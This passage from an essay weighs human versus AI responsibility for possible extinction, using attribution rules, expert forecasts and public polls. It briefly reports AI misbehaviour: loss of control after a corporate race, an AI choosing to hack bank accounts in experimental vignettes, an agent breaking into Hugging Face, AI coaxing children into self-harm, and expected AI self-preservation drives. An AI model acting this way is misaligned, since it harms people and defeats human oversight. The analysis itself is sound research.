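Such an agreement is more realistic if the other side isn't already racing, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is. They don't see the kind of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders, at least in public, don't talk or act as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. The American government has been inconsistent. President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his administration has also let Nvidia ship some of its powerful H200 chips to China. A secret Chinese programme would be hard to rule out, but if there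 isn't one, American talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

Supporters of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), arguing that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a better case for racing in 2024, arguing that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would not attack first and that Washington would want to use its lead for safety. The second assumption looks weak now that Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown.

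People closer to the industry disagree about how much choice anyone has. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one participant expected the pressure to cut corners to be stronger than in the car and chemical industries, because the winner might take everything. Another thought developers could ease the competition with "a little bit of coordination". One suggestion was a mutual insurance company that the developers would own together and use to police one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) counts 1,386 employees who signed July's letter on pacing AI development, so they evidently believed people could still control the speed.

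### Three rules for naming the cause

If a company loses control of an AI that it built in a hurry, and everyone dies, people and AI will both have contributed. There are at least three rules for deciding which to name as the cause:

1. The last-agent rule names whoever, or whatever, acted last before the killing began.
2. The but-for test, a term from law, names any factor without which the extinction would not have happened.
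3. The any-human-decision rule names humans whenever a human decision made the extinction possible.

The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates. Imagine 100 futures in which humanity dies out, in five different ways.

| How everyone dies | Number | Last agent | Would it have happened without AI? | Did a human decision make it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war without AI | 10 | People | Yes | Yes |
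| Pandemic that people make without AI | 10 | People | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic that people make with AI | 20 | People | No | Yes |
| War that an AI system starts by mistake | 10 | AI | No | Yes |
| Loss of control after a corporate race | 50 | AI | No | Yes |
| **Extinctions that count as AI's** | | **60** | **80** | **0** |

Three people could agree on every line of this table and still report that AI causes 60% of extinctions, 80% or none.

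The last-agent figure depends on small details. In the table, an AI system launches the missiles itself. If it only raised a false alarm and a general gave the order, the last agent would be human and AI's share would fall to 50. The mistaken report about the Chinese ship would have led to an attack like that.

Under the but-for test, the shares of different causes can add up to more than 100%. People were necessary for all 100 extinctions and AI for 80, a total of 180. *The causal pie model* uses a lamp to explain why this is not an error. The lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a switch, a power grid and a source of power, and it won't light if any one is missing, so each is 100% responsible and the total is 500%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* points out the same difficulty in working out how much disease comes from smoking, diet and other exposures. So even if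 AI caused 80% of extinctions, humans could have caused more than the other 20%.

### Prediction, prevention and blame

The best rule depends on why someone wants to know the cause. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* gives the example of fire, which always needs oxygen, fuel and something to ignite it. An investigator looks for what ignited a particular fire, such as a short circuit. A city official who wants fewer fires might prevent more of them by reducing stored paper and installing sprinklers.

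The last-agent rule is the most useful of the three for prediction. It puts every extinction in exactly one group, so the shares add up to 100 percent, and it shows whether a forecaster should mainly study what people might do or how AI systems might behave. But it puts a mistaken missile launch in the same group as a takeover, so a careful forecaster would keep all five lines of the table.

The but-for test suits prevention because it shows how many extinctions people would prevent by removing one factor. In the example, a ban on advanced AI that everyone obeyed would prevent 80, as long as nothing else killed everyone. Ending the corporate race without a ban would prevent 50, if the companies were careless because of the race. Stopping people from making deadly germs would prevent 30.

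The name people give a disaster may also be a poor guide to preventing it. *Educational note*, an article about causes in epidemiology, discusses phenylketonuria, an inherited disease that damages the developing brain. The disease requires certain genes and a diet high in phenylalanine, which is found in most protein. Doctors call it genetic but prevent the damage by changing the diet. Likewise, the easiest way to prevent an "AI catastrophe" might be to change how companies behave.

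The any-human-decision rule gives the same answer for every line of the table, so it is relevant only to blame, as is Hiltzik's claim that everything AI does comes down to human activity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, modern legal systems hold only human beings and bodies such as companies and states responsible for harm. California has applied this principle to AI. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code has barred civil defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". They may still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was at fault. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office (2025) mentioned cases in which AI had coaxed children into hurting or killing themselves.

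On its own, the rule would spread blame absurdly far, even to the inventors of the transistor. Courts narrow it by asking whether a person did something wrong and whether the harm was too remote. A later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that in English and American law, a responsible person who freely and deliberately does harm can "break the causal chain" leading back to someone who acted earlier. A terrorist who used a chatbot to design a virus might break the chain leading back to the chatbot's developer. An AI that escaped by itself probably would not, because the law doesn't treat it as a responsible person. The developer might therefore find it harder to avoid blame for losing control of an AI than for someone misusing it.

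A company racing to build AI might excuse itself by saying that a rival would have built the same AI a month later. The excuse works under a strict but-for test, which counts an act as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Every competitor could use the same excuse, so nobody would be to blame. The law rejects similar excuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if one person poisons a victim and another fatally wounds the victim before the poison works, the wound counts as the cause of death. There would be no courts after human extinction, so blame could only help by making people more careful beforehand.

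Most people don't apply any of these rules consistently. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), British and American volunteers read about fictional bank thefts and rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused them. When a user asked an AI to make money and the AI chose to hack bank accounts, the AI scored about 80 and the user 42. When the user ordered the hacking, the user scored 82 and the AI 62, although the AI was still the last to act. The volunteers seem to have cared most about who had chosen to do harm. They also gave a human a higher score than an AI for the same choice. When an AI asked a person to make money and the person chose hacking, the person scored more than 90.

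Carro and Lagnado then added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company learned before release that the AI could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. Volunteers rated the company about as high as the user who had ordered the theft. In the other version, the company skipped the safety tests and the AI chose to hack the banks. Here volunteers rated the company about as high as the AI. Adding the company lowered the user's ratings but barely changed the AI's. The volunteers were willing to blame a company for racing without excusing the AI, though they might judge human extinction differently from a bank theft.

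### When AI makes other threats worse or better

The table lists ten of the nuclear wars as having nothing to do with AI. But AI could make such a war more likely even if no AI system launched a missile or raised a false alarm. Governments can count one another's missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, but they can't measure AI so easily, so two rivals might both expect to win a war. A government might also attack because it feared that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would prevent this, but a government might attack even if its fear was mistaken. China and the United States might fight over Taiwan anyway, and AI could give them another reason to, because many of the world's advanced chips are made there.

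Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that this would happen. Many leaders probably think of superintelligence as science fiction, and such leaders seem unlikely to attack a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They might change their minds if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

If four of those ten wars happened only because of rivalry over AI, AI's share under the but-for test would rise from 80 to 84. Its share under the last-agent rule would stay at 60, because people would still have fired the missiles. The last-agent rule leaves out any effect AI has by changing how people behave.

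AI could also make war and disease less dangerous. It might help scientists notice outbreaks sooner and design vaccines faster, or help an officer in Petrov's position tell sunlight from missiles. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could help governments check compliance with arms treaties, and that economic growth might leave countries with less to fight over. AI advisers might be less prone to emotion and error than human ones. But the political scientist Kenneth Payne, whom they cite, thinks an AI that assumed its opponents were rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that the officials avoided. Defences can also cause trouble, since a perfect missile shield would protect one country but leave its rival afraid that it could no longer deter an attack.

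A table like the one above leaves out extinctions that AI prevents. Suppose the 100 extinctions come from 1,000 possible futures, and that in another 20 of those futures AI prevents a war or pandemic that would have killed everyone. AI's share by the but-for test is still 80 out of 100. But without AI there would be 40 extinctions, the 20 that happen with or without AI plus the 20 that AI prevents. AI would therefore make extinction two and a half times as likely, rather than five times as likely if it prevented none.

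### Does humanity need AI to survive itself?

Some people think humanity is so dangerous to itself that it needs AI to survive. If they mean survival literally, AI has to prevent more extinctions than it causes, which in the example means more than 80. Another 20 human-only extinctions happen even with AI, so people would have to wipe themselves out in more than 100 of the 1,000 futures if they never built it.

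AI can't remove more risk than exists. If people had a 1% chance of wiping themselves out this century without AI, an AI that removed all of that risk but added a 2% risk of its own would still make extinction more likely. Anyone who accepts Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade could conclude that AI doesn't raise the overall risk only if they thought human-only threats were at least as likely to cause extinction over the period in which AI protected us. That is hard to believe for the next few decades, because wars, pandemics and climate change would probably leave survivors.

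The case for accepting some risk from AI in return for protection from other threats is more plausible over a very long period. If human-only threats had a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone each year, the total risk would pass 10% after about a thousand years, and an AI that kept people safe for longer than that might be worth a considerable risk. But this is no reason to hurry. Waiting ten years would add about 0.1 percentage points to the risk from human-only threats. If the extra time for safety research lowered the AI risk from 10% to 9%, the delay would remove about ten times as much risk as it added.

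The claim is also more plausible if it is about global catastrophe rather than extinction. Even then, humanity may not need a superintelligence. A program that designs vaccines or checks radar images doesn't have to be capable of taking over the world, and governments can dismantle warheads without any AI.

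## What forecasters and experts estimate

Many people have estimated how likely AI is to kill everyone, but few have also estimated the chance that nuclear war or disease will. Those few disagree greatly about the size of the risks. Nearly all of them still rank AI as the most likely cause of extinction this century, including forecasters who think nuclear weapons are more likely than AI to kill hundreds of millions of people.

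### Toby Ord's figures

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known set of estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He gave "unaligned" AI a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He gave engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. He put the total from all causes at about 1 in 6. These figures cover all existential catastrophes, not only extinction.

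Ord warned that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a review of the numbers, finds even that margin surprisingly narrow. It also points out that Ord does not say exactly what "unaligned" AI covers, which makes it harder to compare the risks from humans and AI. He writes mostly about a system that seizes control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power to machines. If his 1 in 10 estimate includes misuse, humans would be responsible for part of that risk.

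In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new risk estimates because he thought none had changed very much. He said the climate risk had fallen, partly because the world was no longer on the worst path for emissions. He said the nuclear risk had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and the field's largest donor had stopped funding disarmament work. He knew of no scientific account of how a war with existing arsenals could cause extinction, but he expected the arsenals to grow.

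He called the picture for AI mixed. He was worried that companies were racing, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously. He was somewhat encouraged that language models had read a vast amount about human values and were not inherently agents. The last point is less reassuring now, because companies routinely run language models as agents, and the system that broke into Hugging Face was an OpenAI agent.

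### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ord's figures are one man's judgement, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 people between June and October 2022. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, who had done unusually well in earlier contests on questions that could be settled within about two years. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general.

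The participants made their own forecasts, then joined teams in which they explained their reasoning and tried to change one another's minds. They could revise their numbers until 31 October, and the institute offered money for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Because it could not reward anyone after an extinction for having predicted it, the institute asked participants to guess what the other superforecasters and experts would say on the long-range questions, and rewarded those who guessed best.

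In the tournament, a catastrophe was an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, which would now mean over 800 million people. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, which is slightly looser than everyone dying.

The institute asked about disease separately. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the organisers feared that written arguments about the deadliest germs might suggest ways to misuse them, so they put those questions in a private survey with no discussion. Only seven biology experts answered the final version, while the nuclear figures come from 13 nuclear experts and the AI figures from about 30 AI experts.

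*Some global catastrophic risk estimates* lists forecasts on similar questions by users of the forecasting website Metaculus, as of September 2023. In these forecasts, "near extinction" means that the population falls by at least 95% within 25 years, which could leave 400 million people alive.

| Whose estimate | What they estimated | AI | Nuclear | Engineered germs | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
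| *The Precipice*, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.8% | 9% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Experts on each subject, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 8% | 3% | 20% |
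| Experts on each subject, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | 1% | 6% |
| Metaculus users, 2023 | At least 10% fall in population within five years, by 2100 | 6.16% | 2.86% | 1.52% | – |
| Metaculus users, 2023 | At least 95% fall in population, by 2100 | 3.39% | 0.06% | 0.07% | – |

The tournament figures are medians, so half of each group gave a higher number and half a lower one. All the figures in the table are now old. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Ord wrote his book before the Covid pandemic.

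Outside the tournament, estimates for AI vary even more. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, lists others that run from 0.0005% by 2120 to Ord's 10%, a difference of 20,000 times. (They do not all define the outcome in the same way.)

### From catastrophe to extinction

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, and yet thought AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. A short formula explains how both can be true:

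P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe)

The last term is the chance that a catastrophe, once it has happened, goes on to kill everyone. Dividing the superforecasters' extinction figures by their catastrophe figures gives:

- nuclear weapons: 4% × 1.85% = 0.074%
- AI: 2.13% × 17.8% = 0.38%

By these estimates, about one nuclear catastrophe in 54 would end in extinction, compared with more than one AI catastrophe in six. For natural pandemics, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance of catastrophe and a 0.0018% chance of extinction, or roughly one extinction per 560 catastrophes. These ratios divide one median by another, so they only roughly indicate what any single forecaster believed. The calculation also assumes that every extinction starts with such a catastrophe, but a slow decline in births could cause extinction without one.

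The forecasters' written arguments may explain why the last term varied so much. Many thought it would be hard for a nuclear war to kill even 10% of humanity without hundreds of weapons aimed at cities or a severe nuclear winter, and harder still for it to reach people in remote places. Some thought an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting down remote communities, while others replied that it might only need to succeed once.

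The nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at twice the superforecasters' figure, but their figure for extinction was more than seven times as high. Most of the gap therefore comes from how likely each group thought such a catastrophe was to end in extinction. The institute suspects that the groups differed more over nuclear winter than over the chance of war. The gap is wider for engineered germs. The experts thought one such catastrophe in three would end in extinction, while the superforecasters thought one in 80 would. There were only seven experts, so their figure could easily have been different.

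People who give AI a high extinction risk tend to think an AI disaster would usually kill everyone or nearly everyone. In a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, the estimated chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people this century was 5%, the same as the estimated chance that it would kill everyone. The Metaculus figures imply that more than half of AI catastrophes would kill 95% of humanity.

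The ranking also depends on the deadline. In 2022, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030 (0.001% against 0.0001%). For extinction by 2050, they thought AI was the more likely cause, at 0.03% against 0.01% for nuclear weapons. Even the AI experts gave only a 1.1% chance of extinction from AI by 2050, far below Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years alone.

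### Newer forecasts of smaller disasters

Forecasts made since then mostly concern much smaller events. In October 2024 Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters with a strong record, estimated the chance that various causes would kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. They put war at 23% and a natural pandemic at 22%. They counted an event under every cause involved, much as one would under the but-for test. For example, if an army in a third world war used a germ that an AI had invented, they would count the attack under AI, biological weapons and war.

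The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which it described in *Introducing LEAP*. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the panel's survey of May and June 2026, experts and superforecasters thought it more likely than not that AI would drive a major harmful event by 2050. Such an event could easily leave nearly everyone alive.

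These forecasts can't be added to the table because they don't estimate the last term in the formula. A war that killed a million people would cause less than one eight-hundredth of the deaths needed to meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. The forecasts do suggest that forecasters expect serious trouble from both people and AI well before the end of the century.

### What AI experts say in surveys

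Surveys of AI experts reach many more people than the tournament did, but they usually cover only AI. The research group AI Impacts sent the largest one to thousands of researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that about 40% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from progress in AI. The median respondent did not expect AI to exceed human performance until 2061. Field warns that answers only a few years old may no longer hold.

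Field surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, to find out what beliefs lay behind such estimates. He found two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others had overstated the catastrophic risks. People in the second saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation.

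The two camps' views are closer than those labels suggest. About 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have thought the risks overstated but still worth researchers' concern.

The least worried experts also knew least about the arguments for worrying. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Bostrom's instrumental goals, or knew little more than the name. Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts. That may help, but the worry could come before the knowledge, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. Only 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from one fellowship programme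 in Cambridge, so the percentages are a poor guide to the whole profession.

In late 2025 the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. They took part in three rounds, seeing one another's anonymous ratings and reasons in between. If companies and governments simply carried on as they were, the experts expected the worst harm from five sources:

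- AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design;
- competition between developers;
- weapons and cyberattacks;
- the concentration of power;
- false information.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. They rated dangerous capabilities highest, at 21.5%. Even with practical safeguards in place, they put five risks above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and inequality and unemployment.

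"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify if the losses were large enough. The figures are therefore not extinction estimates and can't be compared directly with the tournament's 3%.

The ratings are more useful on the question of misuse. Three of the five worst risks are mainly things that people do: racing, building weapons and gathering power. That fits the view that people using AI are the nearer danger. But the top-rated risk, dangerous capabilities, covers harm from malicious users, misaligned systems and accidents, so its rating does not show which of these the experts feared most.

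### What the disagreement rests on

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found little sign that people give such different numbers because they want different things. If that were the reason, someone who cares mostly about future generations might worry more about extinction than someone who cares about jobs. The evidence came from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, where many leading AI researchers have appeared.

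They used several language models to analyse what guests had said about AI between 2018 and March 2026. The models identified each conclusion and its premises, including some the speaker had left unstated, and sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. Of the 209 conclusions about extinction risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral.

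Koçak and colleagues next had the models compare optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, pair by pair, and find the root disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled everything else. Causal claims made up 40% of the root disagreements, forecasts 26%, and values only 11%. Current facts made up 19%, though they accounted for 39% of the premises.

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over how quickly AI capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, and thinks people's own AI assistants will block attacks by hostile AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy expects systems to go on improving and modifying themselves, and compares permanent control over them to a perpetual motion machine. He adds that an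 existential disaster allows no second attempt.

Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the arguments they give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. Two human reviewers found nothing invented in 200 of the extracted arguments. This supports the extraction, but it doesn't test the models' classification of which disagreements were fundamental. The method can detect a clash of values, though. Values and definitions played a larger part when guests talked about AI companions, because they disagreed about what counts as a real relationship.

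An earlier, much slower experiment had a similar result. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two sides' views hardly moved closer. According to Koçak and colleagues, they were divided by their causal models, forecasts and ideas of intelligence and control, rather than by their morals.

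The superforecasters and AI experts must disagree partly about when very capable AI will arrive, but the tournament results suggest that they disagree more about what such an AI would do, or what people would do about it. In a closing survey, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Under this shared assumption, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before.

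Disagreements about causes and forecasts should be easier to settle than disagreements about values, because evidence bears on them, but that evidence may come late. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI made surprisingly similar forecasts for 45 shorter-term indicators. If both sides expect much the same from the next few years, what happens in those years will not show which of them is right about the end of the century.

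### The case against the numbers

Michael Vermeer, who worked on the RAND study of whether AI could kill everyone, has called such estimates "prophecies". The word is fair in one respect, because nobody can check forecasts of extinction against a record of outcomes, and nobody would survive to confirm one that came true. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a thousand different days, by contrast, can check whether it rained on about a hundred of them.

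Forecasters can't rely on past frequencies either. AI has no history comparable to that of nuclear weapons, and even after 80 years of nuclear weapons, the tournament's teams could not agree on how many relevant uses to count. Some counted none, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not kill 10% of humanity, and others counted one or two. One team noted that this choice could change the answer tenfold or more.

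The superforecasters earned their record on questions about the near future, so it does not settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute has since checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate overall. But both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

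That is a reason to think their AI figures were too low, since they gave a higher risk when they assumed that powerful AI would arrive. It is harder to say how much too low, because someone who is wrong about the speed of AI progress can still be right that killing everyone would be hard for AI.

The choice of participants may have pushed the experts' figures the other way. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many members of that movement see AI as a leading threat. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential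 risk.

Temperament may also affect the estimates. People who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for germs and nuclear weapons too, although these causes have little in common. A general sense that the world is fragile, or that it is resilient, could produce that pattern. Temperament would affect the size of the estimates more than their order, since a pessimistic forecaster would raise all of them. How a question is asked can also change the answer. Members of the public gave far lower figures when they answered in odds instead of percentages, and nobody has shown that experts don't do the same.

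The participants who best predicted one another's forecasts gave lower risks. The top fifth of the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. Better judges may worry less, but the scoring may also partly reward familiarity with the other forecasters. The superforecasters beat the experts mainly at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to one another.

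The tournament was meant to bring participants' views closer together, but it largely failed. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side had materially moved the other after four months. They think people may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, more so when they could only be proved wrong far in the future. Consistent with this, the most worried participants made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Some participants pointed instead to hastily written notes and waits of a week or more for a reply.

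Karger and colleagues accept that even skilled forecasters have limited ability to predict rare or unprecedented events, but they argue that the exercise can inform high-stakes debates. People already act on guesses about these risks, and writing the guesses down as numbers lets others see how far apart two people are and at which step in their reasoning they start to disagree. The institute also plans to test some of the forecasts. Once the questions about 2030 have answers, it can check whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views about extinction from those who predict badly.

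This reply is a better reason to collect the estimates than to trust any one of them. The difference between 0.38% and 3% is too uncertain to plan around. The ranking of the threats deserves somewhat more weight, because groups with very different outlooks agreed that AI was the most likely to cause extinction this century. But they could all be making the same mistake, especially as many of them had read the same few books.

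Some decisions do not require a precise figure. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 for preventing existential risks, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, although their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight. But when superforecasters were asked to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was spending anything on such risks, their answers in the closing survey gave the most to preventing nuclear catastrophe and the second most to AI.

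## What the public answers, and how the wording changes it

Most of the forecasters who compared the threats ranked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction this century, but most of the public does not. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov showed 1,128 American adults a list of threats and let them pick up to three as the most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first, with 55%, and "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth, with 16%, behind climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid.

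Yet a year later 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some people may have changed their minds, but Americans had given equally mismatched answers within a single month. In April 2023, 46% told YouGov that they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, while only 4% told Rethink Priorities, a research group, that AI was the most likely cause of extinction. These answers are compatible, because someone can be concerned about AI and still think another cause is more likely.

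The table groups the main polls by type of question. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked people to name threats without showing them a list. Two other polls covered only AI. One was a survey of voters in The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). The other was run by the London firm Public First for Politico and reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

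| Type of question | Poll | Wording, in brief | Other answers | AI | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One choice | Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023, 2,444 adults | Single most likely cause of human extinction, from a list | Nuclear war 42%, pandemic 8% | 4% | AI or a human-only threat? |
| Up to three choices | YouGov, Britain, 2023 | Most likely causes of human extinction, from a list | Nuclear war 55%, climate 38%, pandemic 29% | 17% | AI or a human-only threat? |
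| Up to three choices | YouGov, US, August 2025, 1,128 adults | Same | Nuclear war 55%, climate 34%, pandemic 26%, asteroid 22% | 16% | AI or a human-only threat? |
| Up to three choices | YouGov, US, September 2025, 1,101 adults | Same | Nuclear war 51%, climate 35%, pandemic 26%, asteroid 25% | 12% | AI or a human-only threat? |
| Three answers, no list | Elsey and Moss, Britain, July–August 2024, 1,452 adults | Three likeliest causes of extinction in the next 100 years | Climate 58%, nuclear and similar weapons 42%, pandemic 37% | 9% | AI or a human-only threat? |
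| Concern about each threat | YouGov, US, April 2023, 1,000 adults | How concerned are you that each of nine causes will end the human race? | Nuclear weapons 66%, world war 66%, pandemic 53%, climate 52% | 46% | AI or a human-only threat? |
| Concern about AI alone | YouGov, UK, December 2025, about 1,200 adults | Concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity | – | 75% | None of the three |
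| Concern about AI alone | Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026, adults | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | – | 73% | None of the three |
| Likelihood, AI alone | The Argument, US, May–June 2026, 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | – | 27% | None of the three |
| Size of the risk, AI alone | Public First's poll, US, September 2026, 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | – | 63% (moderate or higher) | None of the three |
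| People or AI agents | Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026, adults | Which concerns you more as a source of harm to humanity? | People using AI 52% | Autonomous agents 33% | Misuse or loss of control? (harm, not extinction) |

Only questions that cover several threats help show whether people think AI is more likely than a human-only threat to end humanity, because questions about AI alone don't compare it with anything. Even then, the answers can be ambiguous. "A pandemic" could be natural or engineered, and someone who picked AI might have been thinking of a terrorist using a chatbot. None of these pollsters asked who would be responsible if AI killed everyone.

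### Choosing from a list

The 4% in the Rethink Priorities poll is the share of Americans who ranked AI above every other threat. It doesn't include people who thought AI was almost as dangerous as nuclear war. AI came last of the five threats listed, behind an asteroid.

When people can pick up to three threats, they can include AI without giving up nuclear war, so AI's share is higher. But a threat's share also depends on what else is on the list. In August 2025, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans picked climate change, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked AI. Republicans could have feared AI more, or more Democrats could have already used a choice on climate change. Elsey and Moss suggest the second explanation for a similar pattern in Britain, where supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK seemed the most likely to name AI. It can't fully explain the American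 gap, because people picked only about two threats each on average, so many had a choice left. The gap is also small enough that chance could account for much of it.

YouGov has asked Britons the three-choice question since 2016. In its first report on the question, 38% put nuclear war among the most likely causes of human extinction, followed by climate change (31%), a pandemic (27%) and a meteor (26%). These figures add up to 122%, so people must have chosen more than one cause. The report's headline overstated the result by implying that nearly four in ten people thought nuclear weapons were the single most likely cause.

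YouGov reported that AI stood at 5% in that first British poll, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. No other threat rose over those last 15 months. Yet Britons were no more likely than before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime, and only about one in ten did.

The latest American figure, 12%, comes from YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025). Some Christians believe that the faithful will rise to heaven in the Rapture, and people on social media had predicted it for the week of the poll. Respondents answered ten questions about God, the Bible and the end of the world before the one about extinction. Those questions may have made them think of dangers other than AI, but chance could also explain the fall from 16% to 12%. The polls in the table that make people choose among threats all predate Coxon's resignation, so they can't show whether the warnings of September 2026 moved AI up the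 list.

### Naming threats without a list

Fewer people name AI when they have to think of the threats themselves than when they choose from a list. Elsey and Moss gave 1,452 British adults three blank spaces for the most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They estimate that 9% of British adults would mention AI, about half the share that had picked it from YouGov's list a year earlier. The Existential Risk Observatory had found similar figures with the same method, 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

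The gap between 9% and 17% for AI is more telling than it looks, because the blank-space percentages ought to be higher. Nearly everyone in that survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents mostly picked two. The blank-space figure was higher for climate change, at 58% against 38%, but lower for AI.

Elsey and Moss offer two reasons, which they call speculative. The idea that AI could kill everyone may not occur to people, though they find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. An earlier American survey slightly supports the second reason. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% of Americans thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, but respondents guessed, on average, that 18% of others would agree. They may have been attributing to others a belief they were shy of admitting, but they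 may equally have guessed badly.

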